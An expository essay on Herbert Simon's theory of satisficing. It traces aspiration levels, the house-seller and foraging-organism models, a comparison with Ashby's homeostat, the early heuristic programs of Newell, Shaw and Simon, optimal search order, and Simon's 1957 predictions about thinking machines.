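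The aspiration level changes over a series of choices. Simon proposed what he called a "vague principle" that the level rises when a person easily finds satisfactory alternatives and falls when she has difficulty finding them. For example, an office worker might eat out every day in a town with ten cafés, whose values to her range from 1 to 10. At an aspiration level of 4, seven cafés are satisfactory and she quickly finds one. Her level then rises, and by the time it reaches 9, only two are satisfactory. If the four best cafés close, her searches fail until her level falls to 6, the value of the best one left.

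This is why Simon expected changes in the aspiration level to ensure that a satisfactory solution exists and is nearly unique. The level falls when the search fails, until some option meets it, and rises when the search is easy, until few options do. How far it rises depends on what counts as easy. If the office worker has only half an hour for lunch, she may find the search difficult when her level is 7 and four cafés are still good enough, and her level will stop rising there. In his Nobel lecture, Simon suggested that in the long run such a person might even make the same choices as a maximizer who took search costs into account, though he offered this only as a possibility.

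In the model, people can also respond to failure by widening the search to include more alternatives. They consider fewer again when satisfactory ones are easy to find. Simon called an organism more persistent if it relies more on search and less on changing its aspiration level. If two people can't find a flat in the city centre for $1,000 a month, the more persistent one starts looking in the suburbs, and the other accepts a rent of $1,200. Simon thought that upward and downward adjustments probably differ, though he did not say how.

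Simon's evidence for the wider search was informal. He had given students and friends Modigliani's problem about a hot-dog stand, in which one option led to either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they couldn't compute. They were extremely reluctant to limit themselves to the given options, and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the event.

Simon's central argument was that a person generally does not know the cost of search and has no weights for comparing several kinds of pay-off. An outsider who could measure the pay-offs and the cost of search might calculate how long the person should keep searching, which would make the problem one of maximizing again.

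Simon did not specify how far the aspiration level drops after a failure, or when a person lowers it rather than searching further. Without such rules, it is hard to find a choice that the model excludes, because almost any option could have been the first satisfactory one given the right aspiration level and order of search. Giarlotta and Petralia report that economists still have no generally accepted theory of how aspiration levels change. They also suggest that the meaning of "satisficing" depends so much on context that it may be unclear which behaviour would refute the theory.

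Simon left other complications unfinished. Some choices affect later ones, and planning a whole sequence in advance would take far too much computation. As a compromise, Simon suggested a pay-off with two components, one for what the chooser gets now and one for the position the choice leaves her in, as when she divides her income between spending and saving. Experience can also change the pay-offs, since people learn how much they like a food, such as cheese, by eating it.

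### Selling a house

In the appendix, Simon worked out how a well-informed seller would set his aspiration level. Each day the seller fixes an acceptance price. If the best offer of the day is higher, he sells, and if not, he keeps the house and fixes a new price for the next day. Simon proved that he gets the highest expected sale price with the rule

today's acceptance price = expected sale price if the house does not sell today

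provided that he also sets the best possible prices on the days that follow. An offer above this figure is better than waiting, and an offer below it is worse. If there is a last day on which he will take any offer, he can calculate his prices backwards from there.

Simon gave only the general equation, but some simple figures show how it works. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must sell by day 4. On day 4 he can expect $15,000 on average, so this is his acceptance price on day 3. On day 3 he then has an even chance of an offer above $15,000. Such offers average $17,500, and if none comes he waits for an expected $15,000. His expected price at the start of day 3 is therefore

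0.5 × 17,500 + 0.5 × 15,000 = 16,250

and $16,250 is his acceptance price on day 2. The chance of a better offer on day 2 is 37.5 per cent, and such offers average $18,125, so his acceptance price on day 1 is

0.375 × 18,125 + 0.625 × 16,250 ≈ 16,950

With ten days to sell, the seller would start at about $18,500. If he had unlimited time and lost nothing by waiting, he could hold out for offers as close to $20,000 as he liked. Simon therefore had to assume a last day, falling prices or a discount on money received later.

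Once the seller has his acceptance price, he only needs to compare offers with it. But to calculate that price he needs, in Simon's words, "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of all later offers. Simon thought a seller without this information would simplify. The seller would choose a final date and a price at which he could certainly sell by then. He would set his first acceptance price quite high, watch the offers, and gradually move his price up or down until he gets an offer he accepts.

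In the four-day example, he need not lose much by doing this. The table shows the average results for five sellers, all of whom accept any offer on day 4.

| Seller | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Average sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the probabilities | $16,950 | $16,250 | $15,000 | $17,420 |
| Keeps to $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $17,190 |
| Starts at $19,000, cuts $1,500 a day | $19,000 | $17,500 | $16,000 | $17,100 |
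| Starts at $19,000, cuts $250 a day | $19,000 | $18,750 | $18,500 | $16,440 |
| Takes the first offer | any | – | – | $15,000 |

The seller who cuts his price by $1,500 a day averages less than 2 per cent below the best possible result, and the one who cuts it by $250 averages almost 6 per cent below. A bad starting price can cost more. If offers actually range from $8,000 to $16,000, a seller who starts at $19,000 and cuts $1,500 a day refuses every offer for three days and averages $12,000. A seller who knew the probabilities would average about $13,930. Simon's seller should do better than $12,000, because he watches the offers and can cut his price faster when they are low.

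Simon used the example to concede that people may choose rationally within limits and may also set those limits rationally, as the informed seller does with his acceptance price. He did not regard these as opposing views of rationality, and he asked only that a theory state which level it describes. He also granted that judging which of two rules of thumb is more rational usually requires a broader standard that covers both. Average sale price is such a standard in the table, and a maximizer would try to make it as large as possible.

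## Simon's 1956 organism compared with a regulator

How well a house seller's rule works depends on the offers that come in as well as on the seller. In the 1955 paper Simon concentrated on the chooser and promised a sequel on the environment. That sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), is about an imaginary animal. Simon asked how simple the animal's way of choosing could be while still allowing it to survive.

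### A creature that looks for food

The organism needs only food, and it can explore, eat or rest. It lives on a network of branching paths, where a few branch points, scattered at random, hold enough food for a meal. If it sees food, it walks straight there and eats. Otherwise, it takes any path. When it has eaten enough, it rests.

Its chance of survival depends on four quantities:

- p, the share of branch points that have food
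- d, the number of paths leading on from each point
- v, the number of moves ahead that it can see
- H, the number of moves it can make between meals without starving

The creature sees d points one move away, d² points two moves away, and so on. Each move brings about dᵛ new points into view at the limit of its sight, and the chance that none of them has food is

ρ = (1 − p)^(dᵛ)

It has to see a heap within H − v moves, since it may need another v moves to get there. The chance that it starves before its next meal is therefore

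Q = ρ^(H − v) = (1 − p)^((H − v)dᵛ)

Simon supposed that one point in 10,000 has food, that ten paths lead on from each point, that the creature sees three moves ahead and that H − v is 100. With each move, the creature then sees 1,000 new points and has a roughly 9.5 per cent chance of spotting food. Simon put the risk of starving at one in 10,000, but his arithmetic was rough, and the formula gives about one in 22,000. A creature that found food only by walking into it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of a meal in 100 moves.

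The next table changes one of Simon's figures at a time and otherwise keeps H − v at 100.

| Change | Chance of starving before the next meal |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 22,000 |
| 133 moves to find food instead of 100 | 1 in 600,000 |
| Half as much food | 1 in 150 |
| Sight of two moves instead of three | 37 per cent |
| Sight of four moves instead of three | less than 1 in 10⁴³ |

Sight matters so much because each extra move the organism can see ahead multiplies the number of new points by ten. A third more storage helps far less, but still cuts the risk considerably.

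These are risks for a single meal, and they add up. At one in 22,000, the creature has a chance of between 4 and 5 per cent of starving at some point in a thousand meals. To keep the risk per meal below a chosen level ε, it needs a storage capacity of at least

H = v + log ε / log ρ

In Simon's example, a creature with a 5 per cent chance of seeing food on each move needs to store enough food for about 450 moves to reduce its risk of starving to one in ten billion.

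### Several needs and no utility function

An animal also has to drink, and an economist would expect it to weigh water against food. Simon showed that it can survive without making that comparison if it can store enough of both.

Suppose it can store food for μ moves on top of the H moves that keep it safe while it searches. It can then ignore food for μ moves after each meal, and start exploring when its reserve falls to H. If finding food takes M moves on average, the share of its time that it spends looking is

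λ = M / (M + μ)

With Simon's figures, M is about 10.5, so an extra reserve of 95 moves reduces searching to a tenth of the organism's time. Simon compared this to the two-bin system of stock control, in which a storekeeper orders more bolts when the first bin is empty and uses the second until the delivery comes. This system belongs to the same family as the feedback rules he had studied for factories.

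Water works the same way, with its own threshold and reserve. If the creature needs to spend a tenth of its time looking for food and a fifth looking for water, it has time for both and never needs to decide how much water a meal is worth. It can also look for both at once. Simon calculated that searching for two things takes only one and a half times as long as searching for one, and searching for four takes slightly more than twice as long, if the places that meet each need are rare, equally common and independently scattered.

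The creature does have to choose when it sees food and water at the same moment. Simon suggested that it compare M/S for each, where M is the average number of moves it takes to find more and S is the number of moves its remaining reserve will last. It should choose the one with the higher ratio. Suppose food takes ten moves to find and the creature has enough left for 40, while water takes 20 and it has enough left for 60. The ratios are 0.25 for food and 0.33 for water, so it should drink, even though its food will run out sooner. If it drinks and then has to find food from scratch, it has about a 1.5 per cent chance of starving, compared with about a 4.6 per cent chance of dying of thirst if it eats first.

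Simon noted that this rule maximizes the chance of survival. But it measures hunger and thirst on a common scale of risk, and the creature was supposed to do without a common scale. He also offered a cruder rule, in which the creature looks for whatever it ran short of first and ignores its other need until it succeeds. This wastes effort, but a creature with large reserves can survive the waste.

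Simon considered the objection that even rats learn to take the shorter of two paths to food, which looks like efficiency. He answered that a rat can do this without any mechanism for dividing its time between food and water, and that the time it saves makes such a mechanism less necessary. He also saw some support in laboratory studies of conflict, where experimenters prompt an animal to pursue two goals at once. The animal has difficulty choosing, perhaps because it seldom has to choose between goals in nature and so has no mechanism for doing it.

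The argument depends on the organism having spare time. If food takes 60 per cent of its time and water 50 per cent, it cannot meet both needs in any order. Because both needs are vital, it dies, and a utility function wouldn't help. But a person short of time for both work and friends can have less of each, and then has to decide how much less. Simon conjectured that people lower their aspiration levels until their needs fit into the time they have. He didn't say which level they lower first, and an economist would want to know the rate at which they trade one need for another.

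### The environment's share of the work

Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory of bounded rationality. For example, random wandering works for Simon's organism because its food is also scattered at random. Every path shows it the same number of new points with the same chance of food, so a maximizer with the same eyesight could not pick a better path.

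The surroundings can also make up for weak senses. Suppose the last branch point before each heap smells of food, and the creature has learned what the smell means. It can then stop exploring one move earlier, which Simon treated as equivalent to seeing one move farther. In the table above, that extra move reduces a small risk to practically none.

The same creature may not survive if the same amount of food is distributed differently. If each food point held ten meals but such points were a tenth as common, its chance of starving before reaching the next one would rise from one in 22,000 to 37 per cent. An animal that stayed near each heap until it had finished it would have ten meals for each such search, but it would no longer be wandering at random. Simon's result therefore depends on both the rule and the environment. It shows only that simple rules can be enough for survival, and Simon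 did not claim to have found an animal that uses exactly these rules.

Simon later illustrated the point with an ant on a beach, whose path is complicated because the beach is, while the ant itself may be quite simple (Simon, 1996, *The Sciences of the Artificial*). The boundary between organism and environment is not always clear, however. Simon had already warned in 1955 that part of the "environment" may lie inside the organism's skin, and in the later book he counted a person's memory as part of the environment to which thinking adapts. The 1956 organism's stomach could count as part of either, because the organism has to take the size of its reserve as given when it chooses, just as it does the distance between heaps of food.

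### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby, the British psychiatrist who studied self-regulating systems, had already built a machine that survives, in a sense, with even less. He named it the homeostat. His daughter Jill Ashby recounts in *Biography* that he and his assistant Denis Bannister built it in their spare time at a mental hospital near Gloucester, partly from surplus Royal Air Force bomb-control units. It first worked in March 1948.

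It has four identical units, each with a magnet that can swing to either side of a central position. The further a magnet swings, the more current its unit sends to the coils around all four magnets, its own included. The current pushes each magnet either back to the centre or further out. In a simplified form of the equations in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, a single unit obeys

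acceleration = a × x − velocity

where x is the magnet's distance from the centre and a is the strength of its connection to itself. If a is −1, the magnet swings back and comes to rest, as a thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees. If a is +1, it runs away.

Good settings are harder to find when the units are connected, because whether one unit's settings work depends on the other's. Two units that each have an a of −1 would come to rest on their own. If each pushes the other with a strength of +2 and both magnets are displaced by x, each receives a push of −x + 2x, which drives it outwards. With a connection of +0.5, the push is −x + 0.5x, and both return.

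Strix Research, a website that retells Ashby's account of the machine, counts 32 settings that an operator could adjust by hand. Ashby then let a stepping switch take over settings in each unit. Each switch has 25 positions, with values taken from a table of random numbers, so the four switches have 25⁴ or 390,625 combinations. The machine then works like this:

1. An experimenter disturbs it, for example by reversing one of the connections.
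2. If the magnets return to the centre, the switches stay where they are.
3. If a magnet swings past a fixed limit on either side, a relay moves that unit's switch to its next position.
4. The new values change how all the units affect one another. If the magnet is still outside its limits after a short interval, the switch moves again.
5. Once every magnet stays within its limits, the switches stop, and the machine keeps those settings until something pushes a magnet out again.

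Ashby used the term "essential variables" for quantities that an organism must keep within limits to stay alive, such as body temperature. In the homeostat, the magnets' positions represent these variables. He called a system "ultrastable" if it can recover its stability by changing its own settings. An ordinary thermostat cannot do this. If it is wired backwards, it keeps heating a room that is already warm, whereas a homeostat would try other connections.

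When Ashby showed the homeostat in New York in 1952, at one of the Macy conferences on cybernetics, the audience doubted that random changes alone could support learning and adaptation. The doubt was reasonable, because a random search takes fifty attempts on average if one combination in fifty is stable, but a million if only one in a million is. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated a robot controlled by a homeostat and found that the robot took longer to adapt when the homeostat had more units.

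### Where the satisficer and the regulator differ

The homeostat contains two feedback loops. One corrects the magnets' positions, as in any regulator. The other replaces settings that have failed, and it has every part of Simon's stop rule: a standard (the limits), a test (the relay) and a stop. The homeostat keeps the first combination that works and never compares it with others that might return the magnets faster. In this respect it was a satisficer, which Ashby built eight years before Simon introduced the word.

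Ashby's general theory of regulation, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), treats survival as staying within a certain set of states. A mouse is alive in many possible states and dead in many others, and a good regulator keeps it in the states where it is alive. This amounts to Simon's two-valued pay-off, with 1 for alive and 0 for dead.

The differences are easier to see with Simon's two examples next to the two machines:

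| | Thermostat | Homeostat | Creature | House seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 degrees | within two limits | enough food in reserve | an acceptable price or more |
| After a failure | heats | tries new settings | explores | waits for another offer |
| After a success | waits for the next error | keeps its settings until the next error | rests until hungry | sells and is finished |
| Source of the standard | the user | the builder | its body | the seller, who revises it |

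The homeostat, like the thermostat, can miss its target in either direction. Too much body heat kills, and so does too little. Simon's organism is more like the house seller, because exceeding the target does it no harm. But while the seller welcomes any higher price, the organism has no use for extra food because it has no room to store it.

Regulation also has no natural end, since another disturbance may always come, while the seller's problem is over once he has sold. The organism again falls between the two, because each search ends with a meal but hunger starts another. Simon also gave it a fixed aspiration level, so it lacks the feature he had borrowed from the psychology of aspiration, a level that rises with success and falls with failure. With its thresholds and refills, the 1956 organism is closer to a regulator than to the 1955 satisficer.

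The two kinds of system also test options differently. The homeostat can test a setting only by running on it, and an animal that worked this way could die from a bad guess. A chess player rejects a move after thinking it through, and Simon's organism sees where the food is before it sets off. Seeing just three moves ahead reduced the organism's risk of starvation from almost certain to one in 22,000.

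The two differ most clearly when nothing works. Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what any regulator can do. Suppose ten different disturbances can occur, the regulator has five responses, and under any one response different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of outcomes below two. If only one outcome is acceptable, it will sometimes fail. A person in the same position can decide to accept both. It makes sense to lower aspirations this way for rents and house prices, but not for body temperature.

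The theories also differ in what they take as given. According to Di Paolo's *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (2006), Ashby viewed the organism primarily as a machine without purposes, so he had to explain purposeful behaviour. Simon took the creature's needs as given and asked how it could meet them. But he never regarded regulation as a rival to choice. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he argued that feedback and homeostasis (arrangements that make a system less sensitive to its surroundings) often cope with the future better than prediction does. His example of homeostasis was a stock of goods that keeps a factory running through short-term fluctuations, and the creature's reserve of food serves the same purpose.

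### What Simon took from Ashby

The annotated bibliography that lists Ashby among Simon's influences has a companion, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, which also lists Simon among the people Ashby influenced. Neither gives details, so they don't establish that Simon got the idea of satisficing from Ashby, despite the similarities.

Simon could have known about Ashby's homeostat when he worked out the ideas of the 1955 paper in 1952. *Time* magazine had written about the machine in January 1949, and Ashby's book *Design for a Brain* came out in 1952. Ashby also visited Pittsburgh that March, during a trip to America. Jill Ashby's list of his meetings on the trip includes John Bowman of the Mellon Institute, whom he met in Pittsburgh, as well as Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon, but not Simon.

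Simon had sources other than Ashby for each part of the theory. His book on administrators came out before the homeostat existed, and he already had the concept of feedback from production control and that of the aspiration level from psychology. He himself compared the organism's reserves to stock control. Ashby's work may have encouraged him to combine these ideas, but the evidence for that is circumstantial.

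Simon drew more clearly on Ashby when he wrote about how to search. In a 1962 essay that became a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he imagined a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500. Simon credited Ashby's *Design for a Brain* with the term "selection by components" for this kind of selectivity.

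The homeostat has no such click, because whether one unit's settings work depends on the settings of the others. Ashby concluded that a large system can adapt in a reasonable time only if its parts are partly independent, so that one part can keep what works while the others change. Simon applied the same reasoning to people solving problems, who avoid blind search by noticing signs of progress.

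## Programs that accept a good-enough solution: the Logic Theorist, the General Problem Solver and chess

In the autumn of 1955 Simon's collaborator Allen Newell, a researcher at RAND, began using computer simulation as his main tool for understanding the human mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024). Newell, Simon and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw soon produced the Logic Theorist, the General Problem Solver and a chess program. To write them, they had to answer questions that Simon's 1955 paper had left open, such as where alternatives come from and in what order a searcher examines them.

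### Proving theorems backwards

The Logic Theorist proves theorems from chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic. The chapter deals with "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), where A → B is short for ¬A ∨ B. It starts from five axioms. Three of them are enough for a short example:

| Name | Axiom |
|---|---|
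| Tautology | (A ∨ A) → A |
| Addition | B → (A ∨ B) |
| Permutation | (A ∨ B) → (B ∨ A) |

One way to prove a theorem is to generate every possible proof, shortest first, until one ends in the theorem. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys typing at random would eventually reproduce every book in the museum. The algorithm will eventually find a proof if there is one. But if each line of a proof could continue in 20 ways, there would be 3.2 million proofs of five lines and about 10 trillion of ten.

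The Logic Theorist starts from the formula it has to prove and works backwards, using three methods:

- **Substitution.** Look for an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the goal when other formulas replace its letters.
- **Detachment.** To prove B, look for a known theorem of the form A → B, and make A the new goal.
- **Chaining.** To prove A → C, look for a known theorem A → B and make B → C the new goal, or look for a known B → C and make A → B the new goal.

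Take p ∨ ¬p, the principle that a statement is either true or false. With only the axioms to work from, the three methods can prove it like this:

1. The goal is p ∨ ¬p. Substitution fails, because no axiom can be turned into this formula.
2. Detachment works with Permutation, which becomes (¬p ∨ p) → (p ∨ ¬p). The new goal is ¬p ∨ p, which is the same as p → p.
3. Chaining works with Tautology, which becomes (p ∨ p) → p. The new goal is p → (p ∨ p).
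4. Substitution turns Addition into exactly this formula, and the proof is complete.

These steps leave out the dead ends. In step 2, detachment also works with the other two axioms in the table. Addition would make ¬p the new goal, which cannot be proved because p may be true. Tautology would give (p ∨ ¬p) ∨ (p ∨ ¬p), which is longer than the original goal. The program keeps a list of such goals and works through it until it finds a proof or runs out of goals, time or memory. To shorten the list, it skips theorems that look too different from the goal, for example because they contain a different number of letters. This saves time but can make the program miss a theorem it needs.

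Rules of this kind are heuristics, rules of thumb that reduce the number of possibilities without guaranteeing a solution. In their June 1956 RAND report, *The Logic Theory Machine*, Newell and Simon compared heuristics to the methods of human problem solvers and contrasted them with the systematic algorithms that computers normally used. They had worked through the program by hand before any computer ran it, according to KubeDojo's *The Logic Theorist and GPS*.

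The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* equates this with the work of a talented mathematician, which is generous, since the theorems are elementary. The British Museum algorithm was also a weak comparison. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that used a much better systematic procedure and, within minutes, proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the book's opening chapters on this kind of logic. Proving these theorems therefore didn't require heuristics, but Newell and Simon used them because they wanted to know how people find proofs.

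### Whether a proof can be "good enough"

For the Logic Theorist, "good enough" can only mean a valid proof. A house seller can lower his price from $16,000 to $15,000, but a proof with one false step is invalid. In the terms of the 1955 model, the pay-off has only two values, so the aspiration level cannot fall. If the search fails, the only thing left to adjust is how long to keep searching.

Valid proofs can differ in quality, however. For theorem 2.85, the Logic Theorist found a proof that Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* calls more elegant than Russell and Whitehead's. Newell, Shaw and Simon listed the program as a co-author of an article on the proof, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected. But the program had no measure of elegance and would have stopped at a clumsy proof if it had found one first. It satisficed in this respect, because it accepted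 any valid proof and never looked for a better one.

The British Museum algorithm also stops at the first proof it finds, and because it tries short proofs before long ones, that proof is always as short as possible. A searcher who examines options from best to worst can therefore stop at the first acceptable one and still get the best, but usually has to examine far more options. Hansson and Mayer (2013), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, note that for most applications the time needed to find a shortest solution grows exponentially, and that users therefore prefer satisficing ones. They call the shortest solutions "p-optimal" because length is only one possible measure of quality.

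### The General Problem Solver

The methods of the Logic Theorist apply only to logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon designed the General Problem Solver, or GPS, to separate the method of search from the subject, and presented it in Paris in June 1959. Its main method is means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the present state with the goal. If there is no difference, stop.
2. Pick the most important difference, and an operator (a permitted action) that reduces it.
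3. If the operator can be used now, use it and return to step 1.
4. If not, make it a new goal to reach a state in which the operator can be used, and apply the same procedure to that goal.

Newell and Simon illustrated this with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and a car reduces distance, but his car won't start. It needs a new battery, so getting one becomes the next goal. A repair shop has batteries but doesn't know he needs one, so he has to tell the shop, which he can do by telephone.

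The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that GPS later solved, shows why step 2 selects the most important difference. Three discs sit on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to the right peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. If large discs matter most, the first goal is to move the largest disc to the right peg. The other two are in the way and have to go to the middle peg. The medium disc can't move until the small one is off it, so the small disc goes to the right peg. This is the first move of the shortest solution, which takes seven moves.

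Two moves later, the small disc has to leave the right peg, although it will end up there. A program that only counted the discs on the right peg would score this as a step backwards. GPS can accept the move because it serves a more important goal, but a person has to specify which differences matter most and which operators reduce them. Much of the intelligence needed for a new subject therefore came from whoever described the problem. The National Academy of Sciences memoir reports that Newell went on to work mainly on the limitations and inflexibilities that kept these early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

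Means-ends analysis resembles the feedback loop of a servomechanism, since both measure a gap and act to reduce it. But a thermostat has only one action, and if its boiler breaks, it cannot make repairing the boiler a new goal. GPS is a satisficer only in the same limited sense as the Logic Theorist. It stops as soon as no difference remains, without comparing the solution with others.

### Taking the first acceptable chess move

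A chess player usually can't calculate whether a move wins, so he has to decide what is good enough. Newell, Shaw and Simon built the chess program they described in 1958 around goals such as keeping the king safe, keeping material (the pieces) in balance and controlling the centre. Each goal has a routine that proposes moves to serve it. The program then looks at the opponent's possible replies to a proposed move and gives the move a value.

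This value is a list with an entry for each goal. The program compares two lists entry by entry, starting with the highest-priority goal, so control of the centre matters only between moves that are equal in material. Like the separate aspiration levels of the 1955 model, this method needs no common scale.

The program can choose a move in more than one way. It can analyse all the proposed moves and play the one with the highest value. It can also work with an acceptance level, a value fixed in advance, and play the first move that reaches it. Suppose the level requires even material and a gain of 1 in the centre, and the goals propose three moves:

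| Order | Material | Centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 3 | rejected, since it loses a pawn |
| Second | 0 | 1 | played |
| Third | 1 | 0 | never analysed |

The third move wins a pawn, so it would have ranked first in a full comparison. This is almost exactly the 1955 rule. The program also supplies the theory Simon lacked in 1955 of the order in which alternatives are discovered. The order follows from the program's goals, and anyone who knows the program can work out which move it will play.

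Unlike the house seller, a chess player has to move. If no move reaches the level, the program needs a fallback, such as the best move it has analysed. The programmer also has to choose a sensible level. A program that accepts any move that doesn't lose a piece will play aimlessly, and one that accepts only moves that win a piece will almost always analyse every proposal.

The program played badly. A chess player who had read the RAND articles recalls on the Chess Programming Wiki that he laughed at Simon's forecast of a computer world champion, because he saw nothing in the articles that came close to master play. The program had never played a tournament game, and it showed serious weaknesses in the games it did play. Its poor play is weak evidence about the acceptance level, since a program with so little knowledge of chess would also have played badly if it had always chosen the move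 it valued most.

### Stopping early and searching less

A program can save effort by stopping at the first satisfactory solution or by pruning the search, which means leaving some possibilities unexamined. Descriptions of these programs often confuse the two, though a program can do either without the other. Alex Bernstein's chess program, which he and his colleagues wrote at IBM around the same time, considered only seven plausible moves at each turn but then chose the best of them.

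| Program | What it examines | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| British Museum algorithm | all proofs, shortest first | the first valid one |
| Logic Theorist | steps that its heuristics suggest | the first valid proof |
| Exhaustive chess program | all legal moves to a fixed depth | the best move |
| Bernstein's program | seven plausible moves at each turn | the best move |
| Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program | moves that its goals suggest | the first acceptable move, or the best |

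Some pruning carries no risk. Suppose White has found a move that keeps the game level, and sees that another move loses a pawn to one reply. White can drop the second move without examining Black's other replies, because Black can always choose the one that wins the pawn. This is the idea behind the alpha-beta procedure, which always gives the same result as a full search to the same depth. Its independent inventors include Newell and Simon, John McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno.

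The savings can be compared for a search of four half-moves, two by each side, with 32 choices at each turn:

| Method | Final positions examined |
|---|---|
| Full search | 1,048,576 |
| Seven plausible moves at each turn | 2,401 |
| Alpha-beta, with moves in the best possible order | 2,047 |
| Acceptance level, with moves in the best possible order | 1,024 |

The last figure is the smallest number of positions White must examine to show that a move is acceptable. White needs one good answer to each of Black's 32 replies, and has to check Black's 32 replies to each answer. To show that no other first move is better, White must examine 1,023 more positions. In this ideal case, nearly all of the saving comes from pruning, and stopping at an acceptable move only halves what is left. In practice, moves are never examined in the ideal order, and stopping early can save much more, especially if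 acceptable moves are common.

Later chess programs tried pruning moves by rules of thumb, and for a long time it worked poorly. *Computer Chess and Search* reports that the program Blitz at first discarded some moves in every position after a quick evaluation, but the time saved was often not worth the risk. On a faster Cray computer, its programmers switched to a full search, and as Cray Blitz it won the world computer championship in 1983. The success of Belle, an earlier champion, had already suggested that a deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. Modern programs again prune by rules of thumb, on top of a very fast search. All these programs looked for the best move they could find in the time available, so their results are not evidence against stopping at an acceptable move.

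### The best order when any solution will do

If the searcher takes the first solution she finds, the order of the search determines both which solution she gets and how long it takes. In 1975 Simon and the statistician Joseph Kadane worked out the order that minimizes the expected search time when all solutions are equally good. In their example, treasure chests may be buried at several sites, and the digger wants only one chest. She knows how long each site takes to dig up and how likely it is to hold a chest.

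Suppose site i costs cᵢ days and holds a chest with probability pᵢ, independently of the other sites. If she starts with site 1 and goes on to site 2 only if she finds nothing, her expected cost is c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂. In the opposite order it is c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁. The first figure is lower when

p₁ / c₁ > p₂ / c₂

so she should start with the site that offers the higher chance of success per day of digging. The same comparison applies to any two neighbouring sites in a longer list, and the best order therefore runs from the highest ratio to the lowest.

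Say a hill takes ten days to search and has a 50 per cent chance of holding a chest, a cave takes four days and has a 40 per cent chance, and a well takes two days and has a 5 per cent chance. The ratios of probability to days are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.025.

| Order | Expected days of digging |
|---|---|
| Highest ratio first: cave, hill, well | 10.6 |
| Quickest first: well, cave, hill | 11.5 |
| Likeliest first: hill, cave, well | 12.6 |

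Her chance of finding at least one chest is 71.5 per cent in every case. Barnett, who applied the rule to choosing between methods of solving a problem, pointed out that each method's score is independent of the others, so one can score a new method and insert it in the list without reconsidering the rest.

The calculation gets harder when some sites can be reached only through others. Suppose a garden has a 60 per cent chance of holding a chest, but the digger must spend three days lifting the paving and then two days digging. Lifting the paving never turns up gold, so on its own it has a ratio of zero. The two jobs together have a ratio of 0.6 / 5 = 0.12, which is higher than the cave's, so she should start with the paving. Similarly, a step in a proof may be worth taking only for what it leads to.

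Simon and Kadane also considered more complicated networks, in which several routes may lead to the same site. Orponen and Greiner (1990) note that Simon and Kadane gave no efficient algorithm for finding the best order in such networks, and that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. So a digger who would be content with any chest may still be unable to work out the best way to look for one.

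The treasure hunter satisfices when choosing a chest but maximizes when choosing how to search, since she picks the order of sites with the lowest expected cost. To do this, she needs to know each site's cost and probability of success, information that the chooser in Simon's 1955 model didn't need. Orponen and Greiner asked how many trials a searcher needs to learn unknown probabilities well enough to find a nearly optimal order.

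## Simon's forecasts of intelligent machines and automation

On 14 November 1957, when the Logic Theorist was working but the chess program was still unfinished, Simon gave a speech he had prepared with Newell at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) described the arrangement in *Heuristic Problem Solving* with a line from Genesis: the voice is Jacob's, but the hands are Esau's.

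Simon and Newell told the audience that operations research had succeeded with well-structured problems, such as the paint factory's monthly schedule, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method. Most of an executive's problems are ill-structured. The goal may be vague, as in judging a school system, or the answer may consist of words, as in a policy on sick leave. For many others, nobody has a workable algorithm. Simon and Newell thought heuristic programs would soon handle such problems too. They admitted that successful examples were "still very few", yet claimed that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create".

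### The ten-year predictions

Simon then predicted that within ten years:

1. a digital computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
2. a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
3. a digital computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
4. most theories in psychology would "take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics" of such programs.

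The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in the same journal. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered each one.

The chess forecast failed first. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 1965) that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997, forty years after the address. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that the win took vastly more powerful computers than Simon had.

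Computers also took longer than Simon predicted to produce new mathematics. Ashby praised a geometry program for a new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which he thought the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around AD 300. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. But Simon had predicted that a computer would "discover and prove" a theorem, and a person had thought of this one. By 2026 AI systems were finding and proving new results, so the prediction has come true, decades after its deadline, though people can still disagree about which result was the first important one.

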